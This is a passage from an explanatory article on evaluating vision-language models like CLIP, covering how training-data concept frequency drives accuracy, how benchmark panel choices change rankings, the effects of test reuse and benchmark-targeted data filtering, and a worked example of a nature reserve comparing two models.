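CLIP can therefore combine a familiar class with a familiar style, but it recognises sketches of a class better when it has trained on sketches of that class. The results also depend on the style, and even models trained on the varied mixtures failed on quick doodles. These models trained on far less data than OpenAI's CLIP, so the effects may differ in size at web scale.

### Counting concepts

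A model may also do well because the subject of a picture is common in its training data, whatever the style. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how accuracy depends on concept frequency, the number of training pairs that contain a concept. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets. Most were class names or nouns from captions and prompts. They counted each concept in three steps:

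1. They reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and listed the captions containing the concept. For "tropical kingbird", a caption had to contain both words.
2. They ran an image-tagging model to find the images that showed the concept.
3. They counted the pairs that appeared on both lists.

Checking the images matters because captions can be misleading, as they were for MNIST's digits. Udandarao and colleagues found that the caption and image shared no listed concept in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, the Flickr dataset.

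Udandarao and colleagues then compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models, trained on datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of concept frequency. The pattern also appeared in image retrieval and in the output of 24 image generators. They averaged the results for concepts of similar frequency before plotting them, so the plots don't show how much results vary among individual concepts.

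More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. Concepts that were rare in one dataset also tended to be rare in the others, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though their creators had collected and filtered the data differently. Switching to another web dataset is therefore unlikely to provide many more examples of the rare concepts.

### The cost of one more point

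If f is the number of training pairs that contain a concept, the relation is approximately

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀ f

where b is the number of points gained each time f grows tenfold. To gain Δ points, f has to be multiplied by 10^(Δ/b). Suppose b is 10 and accuracy on a concept with 1,000 pairs is 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the cost grows. Reaching 50% takes 10,000 pairs, and reaching 60% takes 100,000. Each additional point requires about 26% more pairs, which is 260 pairs at the start and 26,000 once the concept has 100,000. This is what Udandarao and colleagues mean by exponential data. The line cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100%.

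The slope b alone does not show how well a model generalises. Suppose one model scores 60% on concepts with ten training pairs and another scores 5%, and both gain ten points for each tenfold increase in pairs. Both need exponentially more data for linear gains in accuracy, but the first has a higher intercept a because it has learned much more about rare concepts from the rest of its training.

To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues built *Let It Wag!*, a dataset of 290 concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, that were among the least frequent in all the training datasets they examined. They downloaded 130,000 images from the web, removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although *Let It Wag!* has fewer than a third as many classes. The gap was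 smaller for stronger models. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on *Let It Wag!*.

### Whether frequency is the cause

Rare concepts may be hard to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. A tropical kingbird, for example, is easier to mistake for something else than a pizza is, because several related birds look like it. Common objects may also have clearer names and test photographs that are easier to classify. Accuracy could therefore rise with a concept's frequency in the training data even if additional training examples made little difference.

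Models might do well on common concepts only because the training data contain images similar to the test images. To try to rule this out, Udandarao and colleagues deleted the 50 million LAION images closest to the test sets and retrained CLIP. Accuracy dropped substantially but still rose with concept frequency. The relation also held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with artificial captions, in which the mix of concepts differs from that of the web. Neither experiment changed the frequency of a concept while keeping everything else the same.

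Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, came closer to doing so. They sorted the images of a filtered DataComp dataset into clusters of similar pictures and changed how often training used each cluster. The number of training examples drawn from a cluster of c images was proportional to c^0.2, so a cluster of a million images supplied only about four times as many examples as a cluster of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as many. The total amount of training stayed the same.

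| Selection of training images | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Balanced by cluster, fixed | 68.0% | 43.7% |
| Random, renewed on every pass | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| Balanced by cluster, renewed on every pass | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Balancing the clusters raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on *Let It Wag!* and by 3 to 3.5 points on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the frequency of training examples affects accuracy on rare concepts. However, clusters are not the same as concepts, and the method also reduces repetition among common images, which may explain the gain on ImageNet. Liang and colleagues improved accuracy on rare concepts without collecting new images, which weakens the most pessimistic reading of the logarithmic relation. In a smaller experiment, weighting all clusters equally worked slightly less well than the formula above.

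The training method also affects how much frequency matters. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on ImageNet's classes depended less on their frequency in the training data for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers trained on similarly unbalanced data. This dependence weakened as the amount of training data grew.

Wen and colleagues traced part of CLIP's lower bias towards common classes to its training batches. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all the classes. CLIP compares it only with the captions in the current batch, so a rare class competes with fewer common ones. When they trained an ordinary classifier with a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. More descriptive captions reduced CLIP's bias further. CLIP also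 benefited from training on concepts outside the test, so accuracy on a concept depends on more than how often that concept appears in the training data.

Some concepts are also easier than others to learn from the same number of examples. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* points out that the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions and refers to a visible colour that looks much the same on shoes and horses. But for a word like "before", a scene before a game looks very different from one before an exam, so examples of one teach a model little about the other.

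There is less evidence about recent models, because their developers rarely disclose the training data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses the frequency of emotion words in Google Books as a substitute for their frequency in the training data. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognise emotions better when the words for them are more common. Books are a poor guide to the number of captioned faces in the training data, and the test has few classes, so the result is only suggestive.

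Removing a concept completely would be a more direct test, but it is difficult. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) removed zebras, bananas and several other concepts from the data used to fine-tune models that answer in words. It deleted an image-caption pair if the caption named the concept or the image probably showed it. The language model component still had information about zebras from its earlier training, and the paper warns that other indirect leaks may have raised the scores.

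### Familiar objects in new combinations

Even a very large dataset cannot include every combination of objects. A model can make up for this if it learns each object separately. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this on two retrieval datasets. For each CLIP model, they selected the test items whose objects all occurred in the training data but never all together.

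When searching for images by caption, the models did about as well on these new combinations as on known ones. They did slightly worse when searching for captions by image. The frequencies of the separate objects predicted success on the new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues combined the frequencies as a geometric mean:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears in a million training pairs and another in a hundred, the geometric mean of their frequencies is 10,000, far below the arithmetic mean of about 500,000. A rare object therefore limits performance even if everything else in the picture is common. In a scene with three objects, any two of them could still have appeared together in training, so the test was less strict than it may sound.

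Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that unusual company also makes common objects harder to recognise. For two words c₁ and c₂, they calculated

PMI = log( p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) × p(c₂)) )

where p is the probability that a caption contains the word or the pair. The result, called pointwise mutual information, is high when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images that each combined an ImageNet object with something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. Larger models reduced the gap only slightly.

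The image generator may simply render unusual pairs less clearly. To reduce this problem, Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap between the most and least usual pairs was still 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs reduced this gap to 1 point but barely changed the pattern on the generated images. The model had therefore not learned a general way to ignore unusual pairings.

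Wiedemer and colleagues used ordinary photographs, so even combinations missing from the training data were plausible, whereas Qu and Xie deliberately included strange pairs. Together, the results suggest that CLIP can recognise familiar objects in new combinations but becomes less reliable as the combinations become more unusual.

### Generalisation or a substitute for it

Researchers disagree about whether to call the benefit of broad training data generalisation. Udandarao and colleagues argue that CLIP's results are not zero-shot generalisation, because they depend largely on the tested concepts being common in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* concludes that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalising to new styles. On this view, collecting more data avoids the problem of generalisation without solving it.

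Mayilvahanan and colleagues' original conclusion supports the opposite view, that varied data teach a model features it can use elsewhere. Coverage cannot explain all of CLIP's success. Qu and Xie counted 21,718 words that each occurred more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. These words form about 236 million possible pairs, and many pictures contain more than two things. A model that could recognise only the combinations in its training data would fail on many ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues' results on LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions also support this view.

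Kempf and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much each view explains. Models trained on all five styles were 24.8 points more accurate on sketches than models trained on photographs alone. Training on the four other styles, without any sketches, accounted for 10.6 of those points, or 43%. That part of the gain is generalisation by any ordinary definition, because the models had no sketches to learn from. The remaining 57% required sketches. Much less transferred to quick doodles, so the share depends on how closely the new style resembles those in the training data.

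A model can also recognise the visual parts of a concept without having learned its name. *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024) tested a small CLIP model on moongates, circular openings in garden walls, and it scored 0%. Further training based on a written description raised this to 60%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. Reaching 100% on moongates lowered ImageNet accuracy to 50.4%. The model could learn to recognise moongates from text, without thousands of photographs of them, because its earlier training on a broad range of other images had already taught it useful visual features.

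## Choosing the datasets and tuning models to them

The people who assemble a panel of datasets decide which skills count towards its average score. Developers then use scores on it to choose between training methods, so their models can gradually become better suited to those datasets than to visual tasks in general.

### What a panel could represent

A panel of datasets can represent a population of tasks, a list of abilities or a particular use, and each aim requires a different way of choosing them.

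Ideally, a benchmark's tasks would be a random sample from a population of tasks. Their average score would then estimate the average over the whole population, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. Zhai and colleagues instead picked VTAB's 19 tasks by hand, because real visual tasks are expensive to collect. They also limited the population by excluding tasks that need outside knowledge, such as grouping objects by the spelling of their names, whereas CLIP's panel includes naming the country where a photograph was taken. Without a list of tasks to draw from, nobody can calculate the margin of error, and adding datasets doesn't remove a bias they all share.

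Evaluating a list of abilities requires enough good tests of each one. The tests don't have to be a random sample, and their number need not reflect how often people use that ability. The difficulty is that researchers can disagree about which abilities belong on the list.

Test images and questions for a particular use should resemble those the user will have, in similar proportions. For example, twelve collections of satellite images could represent a mapping agency's work well, even if they represent human vision badly.

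### Availability, licences and precedent

Radford and colleagues called their own collection of datasets "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP". They suggested creating a new benchmark for zero-shot transfer instead of reusing datasets made for supervised learning.

Two years later, Gadre and colleagues reused most of CLIP's datasets for DataComp, leaving out a few for practical reasons such as licences. To avoid tuning the prompts to individual models, they used CLIP's templates wherever possible and borrowed templates for datasets that had none. For the house-number dataset, for instance, they used MNIST's prompts and class names.

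Using the same datasets as earlier papers keeps results comparable and makes it harder for researchers to pick datasets that favour their own method, but it also preserves the biases of the original selection. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues describe in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) how reviewers ask for results on the usual datasets, so researchers keep using them whether or not they are the best tests. They checked papers about improving pretrained language models, each with more than 500 citations, and all of them used the language benchmark GLUE.

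A shared format can favour one kind of model. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which suits networks that can relate every word of one text to every word of the other. Image panels may have a similar bias, because most of their datasets come with a short list of class names, which suits models trained to match pictures with captions.

### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

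Dehghani and colleagues measured how much the choice of tasks affects which model ranks best. They ranked 32 models on all 19 VTAB tasks, then ranked them again on subsets of those tasks. They did the same for about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

| Tasks used for the ranking | Possible selections | Different winners |
|---|---|---|
| One VTAB task | 19 | 12 |
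| Two VTAB tasks | 171 | 20 |
| One of VTAB's three groups | 3 | 3 |
| One SuperGLUE task | 8 | 6 |
| Four SuperGLUE tasks | 70 | 6 |

They also compared complete rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. The average correlation between a single VTAB task and the full panel was about 0.60. A value of 0.60 means that the two rankings agree on 80% of pairs and disagree on 20%.

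The winner is therefore much less certain than the broad order. Dehghani and colleagues compared ten language-model designs on various selections of SuperGLUE tasks, and three never reached the top five. A panel can be useful for ruling out weak models even if the winner is partly arbitrary.

The number of different winners probably overstates the problem. When several models are nearly tied, luck with the test images can decide which comes first, and the counts do not show how narrow the wins were. Even with twenty different winners across 171 selections, one model could have won most of them.

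*fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark from another field, compares ten models that classify brain activity from near-infrared light measurements. Rankings based on five randomly chosen tasks had a median correlation of 0.92 with the ranking on all 22 tasks, but for 95% of selections the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. With five tasks, typically only two of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, compared with 15 pairs when all 22 tasks were used. The five tasks that an older benchmark had also used gave a correlation of 0.78, lower than most random selections. All these correlations are somewhat inflated because the full ranking includes the selected tasks.

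### Reusing the same test images

Radford and colleagues repeatedly checked CLIP's scores on full validation sets while developing it, although they did not train it on the labels of its test datasets. These validation sets often contain thousands of labelled examples, which someone with a truly zero-shot task would not have.

Choosing the best of many versions inflates its score even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has standard error σ and a developer picks the best of k versions, the expected inflation is at most about

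σ × √(2 ln k)

For 100 versions, this is three standard errors, or about 5 points on KITTI but only 0.6 points on ImageNet and 0.3 points on the average over DataComp's classification tasks. The true inflation is usually smaller, because versions tested on the same images tend to score too high or too low together.

Someone who deliberately exploits the reported scores can inflate them further. Dehghani and colleagues cite a theoretical result that evaluating i times on a test set of N images can raise a score by on the order of √(i/N). For 100 evaluations on 10,000 images, that is on the order of 10 percentage points.

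Ordinary research seems to have done much less harm than this. If years of reuse had fitted classifiers to ImageNet's test images, the most heavily tuned ones should have lost their lead on Recht and colleagues' new test set, but the ranking barely changed. According to Dehghani and colleagues, Roelofs and colleagues also found no significant overfitting of this kind in Kaggle classification contests. Feldman and colleagues offer a partial explanation, that having many classes makes a test set harder to overfit through reuse. By that reasoning, PatchCamelyon, which has two classes, is more vulnerable than ImageNet.

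Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect their new ImageNet images, so these can show whether a model fits the old images too closely, but not whether it fits ImageNet's style too closely. For example, the linear probe that Radford and colleagues fitted to ImageNet gained 5.8 points on the new images but lost accuracy on the other ImageNet variants. A model tuned to ImageNet can therefore do well on the new images and still be worse at recognising the same objects in other kinds of picture.

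### Filtering training data towards the panel

Developers can also tune a model to a panel through its pretraining data. Gadre and colleagues compared several ways of filtering DataComp's pool of web images. One filter uses OpenAI's CLIP to calculate the similarity of each image and its caption, then keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. Another keeps images that resemble ImageNet's, in three steps:

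1. Keep pairs with English captions of sufficient length.
2. Sort the images into 100,000 groups by their CLIP image vectors.
3. Find the group nearest to each ImageNet training image, keep the images in those groups and discard the rest.

Choosing training data by ImageNet accuracy alone can hide a lack of improvement on other tasks. With a pool of 128 million image-text pairs, adding the ImageNet filter to the similarity filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 27.3% to 29.7%, but the average over all 38 tasks stayed at 32.8% and retrieval fell from 25.1% to 23.1%.

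The effect of the ImageNet filter depended on the amount of data. The table shows how many points each score changed when Gadre and colleagues added the filter. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out ImageNet and its six variants.

| Pairs in the pool | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | Retrieval | All 38 tasks | Other 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −2.9 | −3.3 |
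| 128 million | +2.4 | +0.9 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 1.28 billion | +5.3 | +3.4 | +3.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 12.8 billion | +2.8 | +2.4 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 |

With the largest pool, the filter improved results on unrelated tasks too, so it did more than fit the model to ImageNet. It may simply remove many poor images. With the two middle pools, almost all of the benefit was on ImageNet and its variants. The combined filter also keeps fewer than half as many pairs, so training repeats each one more often, which may explain some of the losses on the smallest pool.

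Filtering captions had a stronger side effect. With 1.28 billion pairs, keeping only English captions that contained words from ImageNet's class names raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% without filtering to 56.1%, but lowered the retrieval score from 41.9% to 35.2%.

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2024), in *Data Filtering Networks*, used the panel's datasets more directly. They trained a small CLIP model to select training pairs, then fine-tuned it on the training images of ImageNet and two retrieval datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, all of which are in DataComp's panel. The final model trained on web images that the fine-tuned filter had selected, but not on the panel datasets' images unless the pool contained copies. The table compares models trained on data chosen by the filter with and without fine-tuning. The last row is again calculated from the others.

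| Change due to fine-tuning the filter, in points | 1.28 billion pairs | 12.8 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +5.4 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet variants (6) | +3.2 | +1.8 |
| Retrieval (3) | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Average over 38 tasks | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Average over the other 28 tasks | about +0.3 | about −0.3 |

Fine-tuning the filter improved results on the datasets used for fine-tuning and on closely related ones, but hardly at all elsewhere. Averaging over all 38 tasks makes this look like a small general improvement.

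Fang and colleagues have evidence that their filter does more than select images that resemble ImageNet's. Adding ImageNet's own images to the training data raised accuracy on ImageNet and on the new photographs by Recht and colleagues, but not on sketches, artworks or objects in unusual positions. Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet instead improved accuracy on all of these. They also connected their image encoder to a language model and tested it on three sets of questions about pictures, where it scored 1.3 to 2.8 points higher than OpenAI's encoder of the same type. However, the two encoders were trained on different data, so we can't tell from this result how much the fine-tuning contributed.

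Developers can legitimately use datasets to guide training if they want a model to do well on similar images. If they claim that the model generalises, they should report a separate average that excludes those datasets and closely related ones.

### Abilities, weights and unseen tests

Sorting datasets by ability prevents a skill with many tests from dominating the average. Dehghani and colleagues point out that VTAB's two CLEVR tasks use the same images, which gives those images extra weight, and that results on one of the two correlate negatively with the overall average. An evaluator can reduce this extra weight by averaging within each ability first. But some abilities then depend on very few datasets, so a flaw in a single test can distort a large part of the result.

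Weighting by use is better for a user who knows which tasks matter. The score is then

Σₖ wₖsₖ

where sₖ is the score on task k and wₖ is that task's share of the user's work. This requires information about the work, and someone else's weights may lead to a different choice. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, propose pooling the individual test samples of many datasets instead of relying on fixed test sets. Evaluators could then put together tests for different purposes, but mislabelled samples and gaps in the original datasets would remain in the pool.

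Keeping a test set secret makes it harder to tune models to it. Gadre and colleagues held back three test sets for DataComp and planned to release them after a year. While a test set is secret, outsiders can't check its labels or judge whether it is a good measure. Developers can still tune to it indirectly if the organisers report scores often.

New test sets avoid this problem at first but cost more to produce. They may also be impossible to collect for rare or one-off events, as Arora and Zhang note (discussed in Dehghani et al.).

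An easier check is to test models on an existing dataset from outside the panel. Gadre and colleagues tested theirs on questions about pictures, which were not among the 38 tasks. Accuracy on these questions correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.88, so progress on ImageNet tended to carry over, although CLIP models are generally poor at this task.

### Short panels

Evaluators can save time by dropping tests that add little. Al-Tahan and colleagues selected a smaller set from UniBench's 53 benchmarks that runs in five minutes on a single graphics processor. In their conference slides, they state that eight benchmarks are enough. A small set is useful for frequent checks during training. But if researchers choose it because it reproduces the results of existing models, it may miss a new model's unusual strengths, which the omitted tests might have revealed.

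One safeguard is to test the selection on models that weren't used to make it. *cua-speedrun* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate a computer. It leaves out one model at a time, selects tasks using the others, and estimates the missing model's full score from those tasks. With 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for a random selection that covered different levels of difficulty. But with 49 or 51 tasks, the error was more than 4 points, so the result for 50 may be partly luck. The rankings were more reliable, with correlations above 0.95 for all three sizes.

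Another approach selects individual questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Questions with a large a are the most useful for comparing models whose abilities are close to b.

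The company DatologyAI considered this method for *DatBench*, a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures, which it describes in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026). It concluded that reliable estimates of a and b typically require results from hundreds of varied models, and it had 27. Instead, it calculated how strongly success on each question correlates with a model's overall score:

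r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q))

M₁ is the average score of the models that answer the question correctly, M₀ the average score of the others, s the standard deviation of all the scores, and q the share of models that answer correctly. If half of the models answer correctly and average 60%, the other half average 45%, and s is 10 points, r is 0.75.

DatologyAI first sorted 33 datasets into nine abilities and removed faulty questions, including those that models could answer without the picture. Such questions made up more than 70% of VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. It then kept the questions with the highest r. For document reading, 40% of the questions retained about 90% of the total r. The complete shortened benchmark ran 13 times faster on average.

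The 90% is partly a product of the method, because the same 27 models were used to select the questions and to evaluate the selection. The method also favours questions on which models follow their overall ranking. If a generally weak model is good at one unusual kind of question, those questions get a low or negative r and are removed first. Separating the nine abilities reduces this problem but doesn't remove it within each ability.

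Questions that every model fails have no value by this measure, but they may be the most useful for testing stronger models. DatologyAI reserved up to 20% of the benchmark for such questions after checking that their answers were valid. These questions matter because its 27 models had only 1 to 10 billion parameters, and a question that separates small models may be easy for all the best ones.

DatologyAI also found that random selections of questions quickly reproduced the ranking of its models, because the models differed so much in size. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that a short panel can separate two similar models.

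### A small panel for one use

Suppose a nature reserve wants to sort photographs from 40 automatic cameras into 14 animal species and "empty", without training a classifier. It has to choose between two image-text models, P and Q. Three quarters of its photographs are taken at night.

The reserve could use published results on wildlife photographs to find two promising candidates, but it needs its own images to make the decision. It draws 1,000 daytime and 1,000 night photographs at random from the past year, keeping only one from each burst of nearly identical shots, and asks a biologist to label them. It also labels 500 other photographs for choosing class names and prompts, and tries the same number of prompts for each model. At ten seconds per image, labelling all 2,500 takes about seven hours.

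The results below are invented.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 92% | 84% |
| Night | 68% | 76% |
| Plain mean | 80% | 80% |
| Weighted by use | 74% | 78% |

The plain mean shows no difference, but Q is 4 points better for this reserve. To judge whether the lead could be luck, the reserve can use the share d of photographs that only one of the two models classifies correctly. The standard error of the difference on n photographs is roughly √(d/n). If d is 20%, this is 1.4 points for each group of 1,000, and the weighted difference has a standard error of

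√(0.75² × 1.4² + 0.25² × 1.4²) ≈ 1.1 points

If the photographs were independent, a 4-point lead would be unlikely to be luck. But photographs from the same camera share a background, so the true uncertainty is larger. The reserve can estimate it by repeatedly drawing 40 cameras at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the lead each time.

The average could still hide poor results for a rare species. If the reserve must not miss lynxes, it should collect about 100 lynx photographs separately and report how many each model finds.

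This test would support the claim that Q, with the chosen prompts, sorts this reserve's photographs more accurately than P. We could reasonably expect the same result next year if the cameras and animals stay much the same, and could check this with a few hundred new photographs. The test would not show that Q is better on drone pictures, or that it has better image features, since a linear probe might rank P higher.

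A claim about nature reserves in general would require a sample of reserves, not more photographs from the same 40 cameras. If Q did better in nine out of ten randomly chosen reserves, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.02, which is fair evidence that Q is better in most reserves of the kind sampled.
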